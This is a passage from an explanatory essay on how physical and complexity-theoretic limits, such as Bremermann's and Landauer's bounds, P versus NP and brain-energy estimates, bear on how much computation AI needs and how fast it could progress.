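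Bremermann called this a conjecture and said that his argument did not deal with every complication, but it has held up well. Lloyd used the Margolus-Levitin theorem, which has a firmer basis, to calculate a limit of 5.4 × 10^47 operations per second per gram, within a factor of three of Bremermann's figure.

Bremermann shared the idea in 1960 with a colleague, W. W. Bledsoe, who used it to derive a minimum memory access time for a computer. If a gram can handle 2 × 10^47 bits per second, then in an access time ΔT it can supply at most 2 × 10^47 × ΔT bits. A faster memory therefore has to hold less per gram. It also has to be smaller, because light must cross it within about ΔT, which limits its volume to roughly 4c³ΔT³. Multiplying this volume by the density and the bits per gram gives the largest possible memory, which shrinks as the fourth power of ΔT. At a density of 20 grams per cubic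 centimetre, it falls to two bits, the size of the smallest conceivable machine, when ΔT is about 10^-20 seconds.

The density is an empirical assumption. Osmium, at 22.6 g/cm³, slightly exceeds it, but because of the fourth power the error hardly changes the result. The bound applies only to machines that take one step at a time, since many memories working in parallel can take more steps in total. Grover's search gains little from parallel machines, because a hundred of them finish only ten times sooner than one. At 10^-20 seconds per step, a single machine would take about 10^11 years to run the 2^128 steps needed to find a 256-bit key. Bledsoe's bound alone doesn't give this figure, because it limits the time per step but not the number of steps in a task.

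Bremermann applied his limit to particular tasks. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running for the age of the Earth, could process about 10^93 bits. He compared that figure with the number of possible sequences of moves in chess, which Marvin Minsky had put at about 10^120, and with the number of patterns that a 100 × 100 grid of black or white cells can show, which is 2^10,000, or about 10^3000. Theorem proving also leads to trees of possibilities that grow exponentially. He inferred that the speed of future supercomputers alone would not resolve the difficulties researchers were having with pattern recognition and theorem proving.

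Bremermann's limit does not rule out searching a 256-bit key space. There are 2^256 keys, or about 10^77, which is far below 10^93. An Earth-sized computer working at Bremermann's rate could try them all in under two minutes if each key took one bit. The argument that nobody can search the space therefore depends on the heat released by erasing bits, and on the assumption that the computer erases them.

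The weak step in the arguments about chess and patterns is inferring the amount of work from the number of possibilities. Bremermann's figure of 10^3000 applies only to a program that recognises patterns by going through every possible one, and he knew that programs need not work that way. He pointed out in the same paper that a species with 10,000 genes, each in one of two forms, also has about 10^3000 possible combinations, too many for evolution to have found good ones by trial and error alone. He suspected that sexual reproduction helps by combining partial solutions, and he tested the idea on small numerical problems, with mixed results. He concluded that "we must look for quality, for refinements, for tricks", and that faster computers would help but would not be enough.

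Researchers have since found many such tricks. By 2016 the chess program Komodo had a rating of 3358, according to Gwern, against a peak of about 2882 for the world champion, Magnus Carlsen, and it examined only a tiny fraction of the 10^120 sequences of moves. In 2012 a neural network made a breakthrough in classifying images from ImageNet, a large research collection of photographs. Its input was a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, and some 10^360,000 such images are possible. Bremermann was right that no computer would ever go through all the possibilities, but speed mattered more than he expected. The 2012 network took days to train on graphics processors far faster than any computer of his time.

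Lipton and Regan (2015), in *Transcomputational Problems*, credit Bremermann with seeing the importance of brute-force search almost a decade before computer scientists formulated their central question about it. They also list ways round his limit. People can change the algorithm, accept an approximate answer, or exploit special features of the cases they care about. Mathematicians changed the algorithm for testing whether a number is prime, since trying every divisor is hopeless for even modest-sized numbers but much better methods exist. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, told Regan that his first program was meant to move a knight round a chessboard so that it visited every square. Before running it, he realised that trying every move would take about 10^25 years.

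All these ways around the limit reduce the compute a task requires without changing Bremermann's compute budget. The same is true of the remaining objection, that he considered only classical computers. The Margolus-Levitin theorem also covers quantum computers, so they get no more elementary steps per joule, but they can sometimes do a task in fewer steps.

### Why minimums are hard to prove

Computational complexity is a general theory of how much computation tasks need. Adams (2026), an investor who helped start Facebook's AI laboratory, argues in the post *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is.* that it is a better basis for thinking about what AI can and cannot do than intuitions about intelligence. Complexity theorists study how the work grows with the size of the problem. They call a problem tractable, and place it in the class P, if some method solves it in a number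 of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size n, such as n² or n³. The class NP contains the problems for which a proposed answer can be checked quickly. Scientific American's *Searching for Easy Answers to Hard Computational Questions* compares them to a jigsaw puzzle, since anyone can see at a glance whether it is finished. Finding a key is also an NP problem, because trying out a key is fast.

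Every problem that is quick to solve (the class P) is also quick to check (the class NP). Nobody knows whether the reverse is true, though most experts believe it isn't. In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that some NP problems, now called NP-complete, are as hard as any in the class, so a fast method for one of them would give a fast method for all of NP. Kurt Gödel had already raised a version of the P versus NP question in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, where he remarked that a fast enough method would let a machine replace the mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions.

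It is difficult to prove that a task is hard because the proof must exclude every possible program. For a cipher that comes in versions with longer and longer keys, a proof that no method finds the key in polynomial time would also prove that P and NP differ, because such a method would exist if they were equal. Whether P and NP differ is still an open problem, so no one has proved that a cipher of this sort is secure against every attack.

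Proved minimums tend to come with conditions. Sorting a million items by comparing pairs takes at least about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case, because each comparison has two outcomes and there must be enough sequences of outcomes to distinguish every possible order. But a teacher with a million exam marks between 0 and 100 can go through them once and count how many pupils got each mark. This takes about a million steps and no comparisons between pupils, so the theorem does not apply.

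Lipton and Regan mention Larry Stockmeyer's proof that any circuit able to decide every logical formula of a certain kind that fits into 640 characters must have more gates than there are atoms in the observable universe. This minimum is unconditional and larger than anything that could be physically built, as an impossibility argument requires. But it applies only to circuits that are right about all such formulas. The proof does not rule out a small program that is right about every formula anyone will ever write down.

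Even a proof that P and NP differ would not establish how many operations a task requires, because the theory describes how the number of steps grows with problem size and ignores constant factors. A method that takes 2^(n/100) steps is exponential but needs only about a thousand steps at size 1,000, while one that takes n^100 steps is polynomial but already infeasible at size 10, where it needs 10^100 steps. Comparing a theorem of this kind with a compute budget requires knowing the constants and the problem size, which have to be found by examining real programs and real problems.

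### The worst case and the usual one

Complexity theorists usually classify a problem by its worst case, the hardest example of each size. Even in the worst case, the number of possible solutions can greatly overstate the computation required. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Scientific American counts 12 possible routes for five cities and more than 180,000 for ten, and says that the number for 60 exceeds the number of atoms in the known universe. In 1962, the year of Bremermann's paper, Michael Held and Richard Karp published a method that always finds the shortest route through n cities in about n² × 2^n steps. The steps still grow exponentially, but 60 cities take about 4 × 10^21 steps, which is 58 orders of magnitude fewer than the roughly 7 × 10^79 routes. Scientific American is therefore wrong to say that nobody has found a general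 method that works better than trying every route.

Most instances of a hard problem are also much easier than the worst one. Gwern reports that people have found the shortest tour of 85,900 cities, and that by 2007 they had found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible length. Another NP-complete problem, satisfiability, is to decide whether some choice of true and false makes a logical formula true. Planning programs turn their problems into such formulas, and one program solved a formula with 1.46 million variables and 141 million clauses. Near-optimal solutions also occur in living things. Scientific American cites the neurobiologist Mark Changizi as saying that neurons form connections within about 3 per cent of the best possible arrangement, although finding the best one is a hard problem of the same general type.

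Complexity theory is still relevant in practice. lazygraduatestudent, a commenter on Gwern's essay who studies complexity theory, accepts the usual objections about constants and worst cases but points out that many problems are hard both in theory and in practice. A proof of worst-case hardness is a reason to expect difficulty, but it does not show that the cases an AI would face are hard, and an impossibility argument about AI depends on that.

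### A claimed proof about human-level AI

Some cognitive scientists and computer scientists have tried to prove directly what human-level AI requires. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to show that nobody can feasibly create a system with human-like cognition by training it on data. They conclude that any system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that looks like a mind without being like one.

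They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, working in ideal conditions. She can collect as many error-free examples as she likes of what people do in different situations, and may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Each situation s is a string of n bits, and a set B_s contains the behaviours that people might show in it, out of a larger set B of possible behaviours. She has to find a program A, no longer than some given size, that satisfies

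Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program's behaviour is human-like, and |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing. The margin ε(n) can be small, as long as it shrinks no faster than one divided by a fixed power of n. She doesn't need to succeed every time. The task looks easy, so proving it intractable would be a remarkable result.

The proof is by contradiction and uses a problem that the complexity theorist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 to be intractable. In that problem, someone receives samples that each consist of a string and a single bit. They are told that either a small, fast program predicts the bit perfectly or no small program does noticeably better than guessing, and they must say which. Van Rooij and colleagues suppose that Dr Ingenia has a fast learning method. They give it Hirahara's samples, treating each string as a situation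 and each bit as a behaviour, and test the resulting program on new samples. If the program does better than chance, the first case holds, and if repeated attempts never do better, the second does. Dr Ingenia's method would therefore solve a problem that no fast method can solve, so it cannot exist.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, traces the error to the samples. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system with the full range of human abilities.) Dr Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, but the proof allows samples from any source that a fast program could generate. Failure on those samples doesn't show that the method would fail on human behaviour, which has regularities a learner can exploit, such as chess players' moves obeying the rules. The proof does establish that no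 fast method learns from every possible source, which computer scientists have known in general terms since the 1980s.

Guerzhoy shows that the argument proves too much by replacing "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for ImageNet photographs". Every step still works, so learning to classify the photographs should also be intractable, although researchers have done it. Even learning to tell whether an image is brighter or darker than a fixed level would be intractable. For the same reason, he rejects the claim that the proof gives a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. The ideal conditions make Dr Ingenia's work easier in some ways, but arbitrary data may make it harder in others.

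Guerzhoy sees several obstacles to repairing the proof. It would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, and none exists. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) similarly argues that claims about AGI have no definite meaning until someone specifies which tasks count, how often each comes up and what resources the system may use. It may not help to argue that part of human behaviour is unlearnable because people can carry out complicated procedures, such as encrypting a message, whose results look random. People usually do this with pen and paper, and Guerzhoy notes that including the intermediate steps in the data may make the procedure easy to learn. Without those steps, the unlearnable part may be of no interest, since nobody can predict a message encrypted with a secret random pad and we don't doubt people's intelligence because of it. A repaired proof would also have to allow for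 learning methods that happen to suit human behaviour, as convolutional networks suit photographs.

The objection defeats the proof. Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the original. The reply does not show that human-level AI is feasible, as he acknowledges. Van Rooij and colleagues are also right that human-level AI is not inevitable just because it is possible in principle. However, their paper takes impressive performance by AI systems as a sign that the tests were not rigorous enough, and without the theorem, that claim has to be shown case by case. Even a correct theorem of this type would describe only how the amount of computation grows with n. To conclude anything about the next few decades, one would still have to estimate how large n is for human situations and how many operations the best method needs at that size.

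Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, goes further and questions the assumption behind all such proofs, that P and NP differ. Physical processes on Earth produced organisms that use language. If producing such organisms is intractable, then either P equals NP or an exponentially unlikely event took place here, and he thinks it more reasonable to doubt the assumption than to believe in the event. *Computation complexity of AGI design*, an online post, takes the second option, the unlikely event. It suggests that designing a general intelligence from scratch may well be intractable and that evolution succeeded by luck. On this view, we should expect to find such luck in our own past however rare it is, because we would not exist without it.

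Both positions assume more than complexity theory provides. An intractable problem can have easy small cases, so a single success by evolution contradicts the assumption or the claim of intractability only if evolution faced a large case. The argument from luck does show, however, that human existence is only weak evidence that general intelligence was easy to reach.

### From hard problems to weak AI

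According to a looser argument from complexity, human-level AI will exist but would not change much. Gwern reconstructs the argument from two articles by the writer Ramez Naam. Its premises are that most tasks that matter are in hard complexity classes, that even the best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger cases than its rivals and gains only slightly from doing so, and that small gains have small long-term effects. The conclusion is that highly capable AI would have small effects.

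The evidence from tours and logical formulas counts against the opening premise, since an agent rarely needs exact answers to the worst cases. Gwern also doubts that small advantages stay small. Komodo's rating gives it an expected score of 94 per cent in one game against Carlsen at his peak, which becomes a 99.8 per cent chance of winning a five-game match. Chess is hard in the theorists' sense for both players, and the theory has no bearing on which of them is better.

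Naam also argues that AI will not improve itself very fast. He supposes that the difficulty of designing an intelligence might grow with the square of that intelligence. An AI twice as capable as the team that built it could then design a successor only 1.4 times as capable as the team, or 70 per cent as capable as the AI itself. Gwern objects that the AI could copy itself and get 100 per cent, and that the calculation holds computing power fixed when an AI could acquire more. The more basic problem is that the argument depends on the exponent of two, which Naam borrows by analogy from computational chemistry, where the fastest approximate methods scale quadratically. No theorem gives an exponent for the difficulty of designing minds, or even a unit of intelligence in which to express one.

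Gwern concludes that anyone who wants to limit an AI by its computing resources needs a far more detailed analysis, linking algorithms to performance on real tasks and performance to its consequences. Some such limits probably exist, and lazygraduatestudent suggests that AI may never be able to predict chaotic systems really well. In the atmosphere, for example, small errors in the measured starting state grow exponentially. If they double every two days, extending a forecast by twenty days takes measurements about a thousand times as precise, however good the forecaster is. The form of that limit can be derived mathematically, but meteorologists have to measure how fast errors double in the atmosphere.

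## From joules to operations

Landauer's limit sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, but an argument about AI depends on how many useful operations a given amount of energy allows. Calculating that number also requires knowing how many erasures each operation needs, which the limit does not specify. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, written for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) tries to make this connection and calls the approach the limit method. His other three methods start from nerve cells, from tasks that machines already perform, and from communication inside the brain.

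### What twenty watts will pay for

The brain uses between 10 and 20 watts, and Carlsmith takes the higher figure to be safe. Perhaps 40 per cent of that energy keeps cells alive rather than supporting signalling, but including it changes the answer by less than a factor of two. He sets the temperature at 310 K, that of the blood and skull, because the brain's heat has to leave through them even on a cold day. Erasing a bit then releases at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, so 20 watts allows at most about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. Up to this point the calculation uses only physics and two measurements of the body.

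The next step is to convert erasures into FLOPs. A computer that multiplies two n-bit numbers and keeps an n-bit answer starts with 2n bits and ends with n, so it erases at least n bits unless it saves one of the inputs. Real circuits erase more because they also discard intermediate results. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the most efficient current digital multiplier design erases 8n² bits, which is 512 for 8-bit numbers. The table shows how much computation 20 watts would allow under different assumptions. For comparison, its last row uses the vendor's peak figure for a current chip.

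| Assumption about each operation | Operations per second on 20 watts |
|---|---|
| It erases one bit | 7 × 10^21 |
| A 4-bit FLOP that erases 4 bits | 2 × 10^21 |
| An 8-bit FLOP that erases 8 bits | 9 × 10^20 |
| A 4-bit multiplication that erases 128 bits | 5 × 10^19 |
| An 8-bit multiplication that erases 512 bits | 1 × 10^19 |
| An FP16 operation on Nvidia's B200 | 8 × 10^13 |

All rows but the last apply the same physical limit to the same power, but their results differ by a factor of about 500 because they make different assumptions about arithmetic circuits. Any argument that derives a number of FLOPs from Landauer's limit, including one by the research organisation Forethought about how far AI could progress, has to make such an assumption.

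For a computer, an engineer can settle the question by inspecting the circuit. The brain is harder, because it doesn't perform FLOPs. Carlsmith explains the problem by extending his comparison with bridges. Suppose every brick needs a pound of mortar, and the builders of the old bridge used no more than 100,000 pounds. If the bridge is brick, 100,000 bricks are enough to build another one, but if it is steel, we can't infer from the mortar how many bricks would do the same job. The brain's erasures are like the mortar, and FLOPs are like the bricks. We don't know that the brain is like the brick bridge, so we can't assume that a limit on its erasures also limits the FLOPs needed to do what it does.

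In principle, a long calculation can be done without erasing any information. Factoring the product of two primes, for example, loses no information, because no other pair of primes gives that product. Landauer's limit therefore sets no minimum heat for the task, although a computer may need an enormous number of FLOPs to do it. If the brain worked this way, the number of bits it erases would not bound the FLOPs needed to imitate it.

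The figure of 7 × 10^21 erasures a second would be an upper bound on the FLOP/s required if two further claims were true, neither of which follows from Landauer's limit. The first is that a useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit on average. The second is that one FLOP is enough to reproduce whatever matters about that operation.

### Why Carlsmith accepts the bound anyway

Some of Carlsmith's reasons concern the kind of computation that an animal needs. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), Jess Riedel, a physicist at NTT Research, gives the example of a rock flying at someone's head. Trillions of photons scatter from the rock towards the eye, and the brain has to reduce them to a decision to dodge left or right, discarding nearly all the information. Jared Kaplan, then a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, expects about one erasure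 per operation in computing systems generally, because a system rarely does a long series of complicated things with one bit before discarding it (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020*, 2020). Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, saw a gap in this reasoning, since if evolution had found components that compute without erasing, brains might have relied on them from the start.

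Carlsmith finds the reasons based on heat given off by the brain's parts stronger. A nerve cell signals by firing a spike, a brief electrical pulse, and a typical spike in the cortex releases 10^10 to 10^11 kT. Even one molecule of ATP, the fuel that powers cells, releases about 25 kT. Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do as much computing as one FLOP. The brain uses at most about 2 × 10^20 ATP molecules a second, so if he is right, fewer than 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s would be enough to match it.

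This estimate is much lower than 7 × 10^21, but it makes no use of Landauer's limit. Carlsmith recognises this, and remarks that kT ln 2 is no longer a special number once the argument is about how wasteful the brain's parts are. The argument now depends on a biological premise, that the brain has no unnoticed process that is far more efficient. Cells do contain efficient machinery. A paper co-written by the Santa Fe physicist David Wolpert found that ribosomes, which build proteins, come within about two orders of magnitude of Landauer's limit. Wolpert expects neurons to be much less efficient but says he doesn't know. Michael Frank, who works on computers that avoid erasure, thinks some nearly reversible processes in the brain may take part in its computing.

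Carlsmith thinks it very unlikely that matching the brain takes more than about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, and he suspects that 10^20 would be more than enough. He bases this on the confidence of the experts he consulted, the plausibility of their arguments, and the lower figures from most of his other methods. He warns that he did not choose the experts to be representative, and that they may lean towards low requirements.

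The three physicists agree that the bound is probably far too high, but they differ over how sound it is. Kaplan compares it to using the population of the world as an upper bound on the number of fraudulent votes in a US presidential election, though he still thinks it is a useful reply to people who say we have no idea how much the brain computes. Riedel is very convinced that the brain erases no more than about 10^22 bits a second, but he thinks a bound on FLOPs follows only if the brain's computation is digital, or is analogue computation that a digital computer can simulate without much extra work. He would find it "fairly shocking" if this condition failed.

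Wolpert is the most cautious. Landauer's principle applies to drops in entropy at each step of a calculation, whereas a brain constantly takes in new information while its total entropy hardly changes. Its bits are also correlated over long distances, and it has more than one reservoir of heat. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020), he accepts the calculation as a rough first estimate that might appear in a popular science magazine but not in a physics journal. A rigorous version would take a large research project. Even so, he thinks anyone who believes the brain needs much more than 10^22 FLOP/s has to respond to the rough estimate.

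### Computing without erasing

Landauer noticed in 1961 that a machine can avoid erasing information by saving it instead. For example, adding 5 and 7 gives 12, and nobody can recover the two inputs from the 12 alone. A machine that also keeps the 7 can work out the 5, so no information is lost. But the machine must then store more and more of this extra information as it computes.

In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed how to perform any computation reversibly, meaning in steps that a machine could undo. According to *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (2026), a computation of t steps still takes a number of steps proportional to t, but its memory use also grows in proportion to t, because the machine records its entire history. To clear this record without irreversibly erasing it, the machine copies the answer into blank memory, then runs the whole computation backwards until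 only the original input and the copied answer remain. Later versions use much less memory by rewinding in stages. Riedel says that a method Bennett published in 1989 is at worst two or three times slower than the ordinary computation.

Wolpert argues that reversible computing saves no energy in a reusable machine. He reasons that returning the machine to its starting state requires erasing everything it stored along the way, as well as the old input to make room for a new one, which cancels any savings. He says that statistical physicists now regard reversible computing as a non-starter.

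He is right about the input, but rewinding answers his point about the stored history. Suppose a computation takes 10^12 steps to turn a 1,000-bit input into a 1,000-bit answer. If every step erases a bit, an ordinary machine erases 10^12 bits. A reversible machine that rewinds has only 2,000 bits to erase before the next job, which is 500 million times fewer. Riedel makes the same reply in general terms, saying that most interesting computations use far more intermediate memory than their input and output take up. The saving would be small for a machine that does little work on a lot of fresh data, such as one that filters a video stream. Although Carlsmith reports that some controversy continues over the erasures involved in reading inputs and writing outputs, in theory the argument favours reversible computing.

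It does not follow that anyone can build a useful reversible computer. Wolpert rightly distinguishes logically reversible computations, which lose no information, from thermodynamically reversible processes, which create no entropy overall. A logically reversible program can run on hardware that wastes a lot of heat through friction, electrical resistance and leaks. Avoiding erasures saves only the heat that Landauer's limit requires. Riedel says that if a chip gives off thousands of kT per operation, switching to reversible logic isn't worth the trouble. According to Carlsmith, digital computers give off 10^5 to 10^6 times the Landauer minimum for each bit they erase, and engineers expect progress to level off between 10^3 and 10^5 times that minimum.

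Bennett's *Notes on Landauer's principle, Reversible Computation and Maxwell's Demon* claims only that suitable hardware could, in principle, do a logically reversible computation without creating entropy. In *Back to the Future* (2018), Frank urges engineers to build that hardware. He argues that it could be many orders of magnitude more efficient than any computer that erases bits, although few researchers have worked on it. He acknowledges that the engineering is hard, and says it would make today's best devices look as crude as chiselled stone tablets. The main obstacle, he says, is that such a device gives off more heat the faster it runs.

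A theorist who uses Landauer's limit to set a compute budget therefore has to decide whether to allow reversible machines. For reversible machines, the limit caps erasures per joule but sets no fixed ceiling on operations per joule. Ruling them out gives a ceiling that depends on a forecast about engineering.

### Is the brain close to the limit?

In late 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed that the brain is about six orders of magnitude short of the thermodynamic limit on efficiency. According to Jacob Cannell, Yudkowsky's reason was that neurons pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of their fibres to send a signal. Cannell's online post *Brain Efficiency* argues that the brain is within about one order of magnitude of the limit for a machine of its size. Someone who admired the post but could not tell whether it was right offered a *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*.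 A critic later replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*. Cannell and the critic disagree about the energy needed to store a bit reliably, to move it, and to multiply two numbers.

Both sides measure these tiny energies in electronvolts (1 electronvolt is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules). At room temperature the Landauer limit, kT ln 2, is about 0.018 electronvolts. Cannell argues that this is too low for any working computer, because random thermal motion would keep flipping the bits. By his figures, a bit held by 0.02 electronvolts is wrong 49 per cent of the time, and a bit held by 0.1 electronvolts is wrong 1 per cent of the time. Reliable computing takes about 1 electronvolt, roughly fifty times the Landauer limit.

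The critic accepts that a reliable bit needs a large store of energy, but denies that the machine must turn this energy into heat. A machine could in principle recover most of it when it erases the bit. Cannell replied that kT ln 2 applies only to an erasure that takes nearly unlimited time or fails half the time. He is right about time, since when Bérut and colleagues erased bits with a glass bead, the heat approached the limit only as they slowed the process. But an erasure that fails half the time leaves the bit as random as it was, so its entropy doesn't fall and the minimum heat is zero. The generalised bound gives 92 per cent of kT ln 2 for an erasure that fails 1 per cent of the time, and exactly kT ln 2 for one that never fails. The critic is therefore right about the physics. Whether anyone can build a fast machine that recovers the energy is an engineering question, and ordinary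 chips don't recover it.

Cannell's next argument is about wires, which take up most of the space in both brains and chips. He treats a wire as a row of segments about a nanometre long and assumes that each segment uses about one electronvolt per bit, which comes to about 100 femtojoules (10^-13 joules) per millimetre. For all the brain's wiring, at an average of ten bits per second, the total is about one watt, and he says the power the brain actually uses for signalling is within about an order of magnitude of this. The critic objects that thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and whoever launched it could recover the launch energy by slowing it down.

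Cannell's figure for present wires is sound. Ho and colleagues, cited earlier, put the capacitance of a chip's wires at about two picofarads per centimetre, and charging a millimetre of such wire to one volt takes the same 100 femtojoules. But engineers choose the voltage, and at a tenth of a volt the energy falls a hundredfold. Light and superconductors can also carry signals with much less loss. Cannell considers optical parts too bulky for the short distances inside a chip and superconductors impractical for the foreseeable future, while the critic notes that some superconductors already work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. This is again a dispute about engineering, and a claim that nobody will ever find a better wire would have to cover wires not yet invented.

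The argument about multiplication depends more on biology. Cannell treats each synapse, the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another, as an analogue multiplier, which represents a number by an amount of charge instead of by digits. Because of noise, doubling the precision takes about four times as many charged particles. He estimates that a multiplication as precise as an 8-bit digital one takes about 100,000 particles, which is close to the number that cross a synapse when it transmits a signal. The critic estimates that this requires about 6,000 electronvolts of energy. A digital multiplier has to erase at most the 16 bits of its inputs, which takes 0.32 electronvolts.

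The critic's figure is a minimum, but only for a multiplier that does all its intermediate steps reversibly. The most efficient present design, with the 512 erasures that Carlsmith cites, would release about 9 electronvolts at the Landauer limit and about 500 if each erasure released one electronvolt. Wiring would add to both figures. Cannell's calculation is also sensitive to his assumption about precision. He cites measurements of about 5 bits in synapses of the hippocampus, which would make the number of particles some sixty times smaller, but he argues that the most precise synapses dominate the total. The relation between noise and the number of particles follows from physics, but the precision the brain needs can be established only by neuroscience.

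In the later discussion, Cannell agreed that he should have written "limits for conventional computation", by which he means computers that erase bits and lose the energy stored in their wires. That change removes much of the disagreement, because the brain could be six orders of magnitude from the thermodynamic limit and still be fairly close to what ordinary wires and switches allow. Cannell still thinks Yudkowsky was mistaken, because he reads Yudkowsky's claim as being about conventional machines. The critic thinks the claim may have been broader.

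### The room left in present chips

In a 2023 study published by the research institute Epoch AI, Ho and colleagues independently estimate how many 4-bit FLOPs a conventional CMOS chip could ever perform per joule. They add up the energy needed to switch transistors and charge the wires between them, ignoring smaller losses such as leakage.

They estimate the number of switches per FLOP from a known circuit for multiplying 4-bit numbers. The circuit has roughly 300 transistors, about a tenth of which switch at once, so their minimum is 30 switches. A real processor also needs transistors to control the calculation, and they estimate that the H100 uses about ten times as many transistors per operation as a bare multiplier would. They therefore use a range of 30 to 3,000 switches per FLOP. They assume an energy per switch of about 10 to 350 times kT ln 2 and a voltage of 0.1 to 0.6 volts. The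 theoretical minimum voltage is 0.036 volts, but they reject it because correcting the resulting errors would use more energy than the lower voltage saved.

Drawing values at random from all these ranges gives a typical answer of 4.7 × 10^15 FP4 operations per joule. Ho and colleagues assume that energy per operation grows with the square of the number of bits, so this equals 2.9 × 10^14 FP16 operations per joule, about 207 times the H100's efficiency. They estimate a 50 per cent chance that improvement will stop before that point. The range within one standard deviation is about 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency. The newer B200 has already achieved part of this gain, leaving a factor of about 70 in FP16 by the vendor's peak figure.

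This limit is a forecast about one technology, and it depends on several assumptions that a law of physics would not. Ho and colleagues assume that chips will go on erasing bits and wasting the stored energy, compute digitally with electric charge, and keep memory separate from the processor. They exclude reversible, optical and analogue computers, chips that compute inside their memory, and carbon nanotube wires. Their typical limit would allow about 9 × 10^16 FP4 operations a second at 20 watts. That is roughly 600 times fewer than the 5 × 10^19 that Landauer's limit allows for a 4-bit multiplication with 128 erasures.

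Their result supports Cannell's view of ordinary hardware. He had estimated that the GPUs of 2021, the processors that run most AI systems, were one or two orders of magnitude from their practical limits. Ho and colleagues put the gap for a 2023 GPU at a little over two orders of magnitude. Neither estimate supports the idea that conventional chips could still improve by six.

### From efficiency to the pace of progress

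The dispute matters to both sides because it bears on takeoff, the period in which AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Cannell reasons that if the brain were six orders of magnitude from the practical limits, hardware could improve a millionfold after it matched the brain. That is perhaps two decades of progress at recent rates, and AI systems doing the research might achieve it much faster. If the brain is already near those limits, hardware that matches it will have little room left to improve, and takeoff would be slower. He expects rapid but fairly smooth progress, with the most extreme changes around 2048, and thinks the greatest advantage of digital minds will be their speed.

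Yudkowsky's view, as Cannell describes it, is that an AI not much smarter than people repeatedly rewrites its own code until it is many orders of magnitude more efficient. Several people in the discussion pointed out that thermodynamics has no bearing on this, since better code changes the number of operations a task takes, not the heat each one releases. Others argued that an AI able to design much better hardware could also take off, and that one route to takeoff is enough. Cannell replied that he only had to assess the scenario Yudkowsky described. He compared this to calculating that the next nuclear test will not ignite the atmosphere, which does not require showing that no future technology could.

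An AI can also use more power than a brain. One commenter noted that the brain's power depends on how much food our ancestors could find, and its size on what could fit through the birth canal. A data centre faces neither constraint. Cannell accepts this but says that building at scale takes time and money, and that Nvidia was not then making a million high-end GPUs a year. Ho and colleagues' figures suggest that electricity was not the main obstacle when they wrote. An H100 cost about $30,000, and running it for five years at ten cents per kilowatt-hour cost about $3,000. If chips became almost free, the price of computing would depend mainly on energy. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar of electricity would power at most about 10^22 FP16 operations on chips at their estimated limit of energy efficiency.

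Cannell also has to claim that the brain's software is efficient, because otherwise better algorithms could supply the missing orders of magnitude. He calls this part of his case "softer and less quantitative", and bases it on his record of predicting the success of large neural networks and on the fact that the same evolutionary process produced both the brain's hardware and its software. One commenter replied that people differ enormously in what they can do with brains that use about the same power. Cannell attributes those differences to training and experience as well as to differences in the brain's hardware. Even if each synapse works as efficiently as physics allows, a brain may perform far more operations than its tasks require, and the energy figures from both sides do not show how many operations those tasks require.

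## Requirements estimated from the human brain

Researchers have to look at what the brain does, as well as the energy it uses, to learn how many operations its tasks require. Carlsmith gives most weight to the mechanistic method, which counts the signals between nerve cells. He also uses a functional method, which takes a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do and scales the computation up to the whole brain. Both methods estimate running compute. Other writers have used the results to estimate training compute, based on how much computation a person performs while growing up or how much evolution needed to produce people.

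### Counting the brain's signals

Carlsmith assumes that what happens inside a cell matters to a person's abilities only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. A program that reproduced those signals for every cell could then do what the brain does, even if it left out most of the biology.

The brain has about 10^11 neurons, connected by 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. Carlsmith thinks the average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. Each spike reaches all of the neuron's outgoing synapses, so multiplying the number of synapses by the firing rate gives 10^13 to 10^15 spike arrivals a second. In the simplest models, each arrival adds a fixed amount to the charge of the receiving neuron, which takes a computer about one FLOP. He allows up to 100 FLOP in case synapses do something more complicated. The resulting estimate is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

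A program must also work out when each neuron fires. The amount of computation this takes depends on how closely the program models the neuron's physical workings.

| Model of a neuron's firing | FLOP per millisecond | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| The simple unit used in artificial neural networks, updated every 10 milliseconds | 0.1 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's model, two short equations | 13 | about 10^15 |
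| The Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which track the flow of charged particles | 1,200 | about 10^17 |
| A neural network trained to imitate a detailed simulation of one cell | 10^7 | about 10^21 |
| The detailed simulation itself | perhaps 10^10 | perhaps 10^24 |

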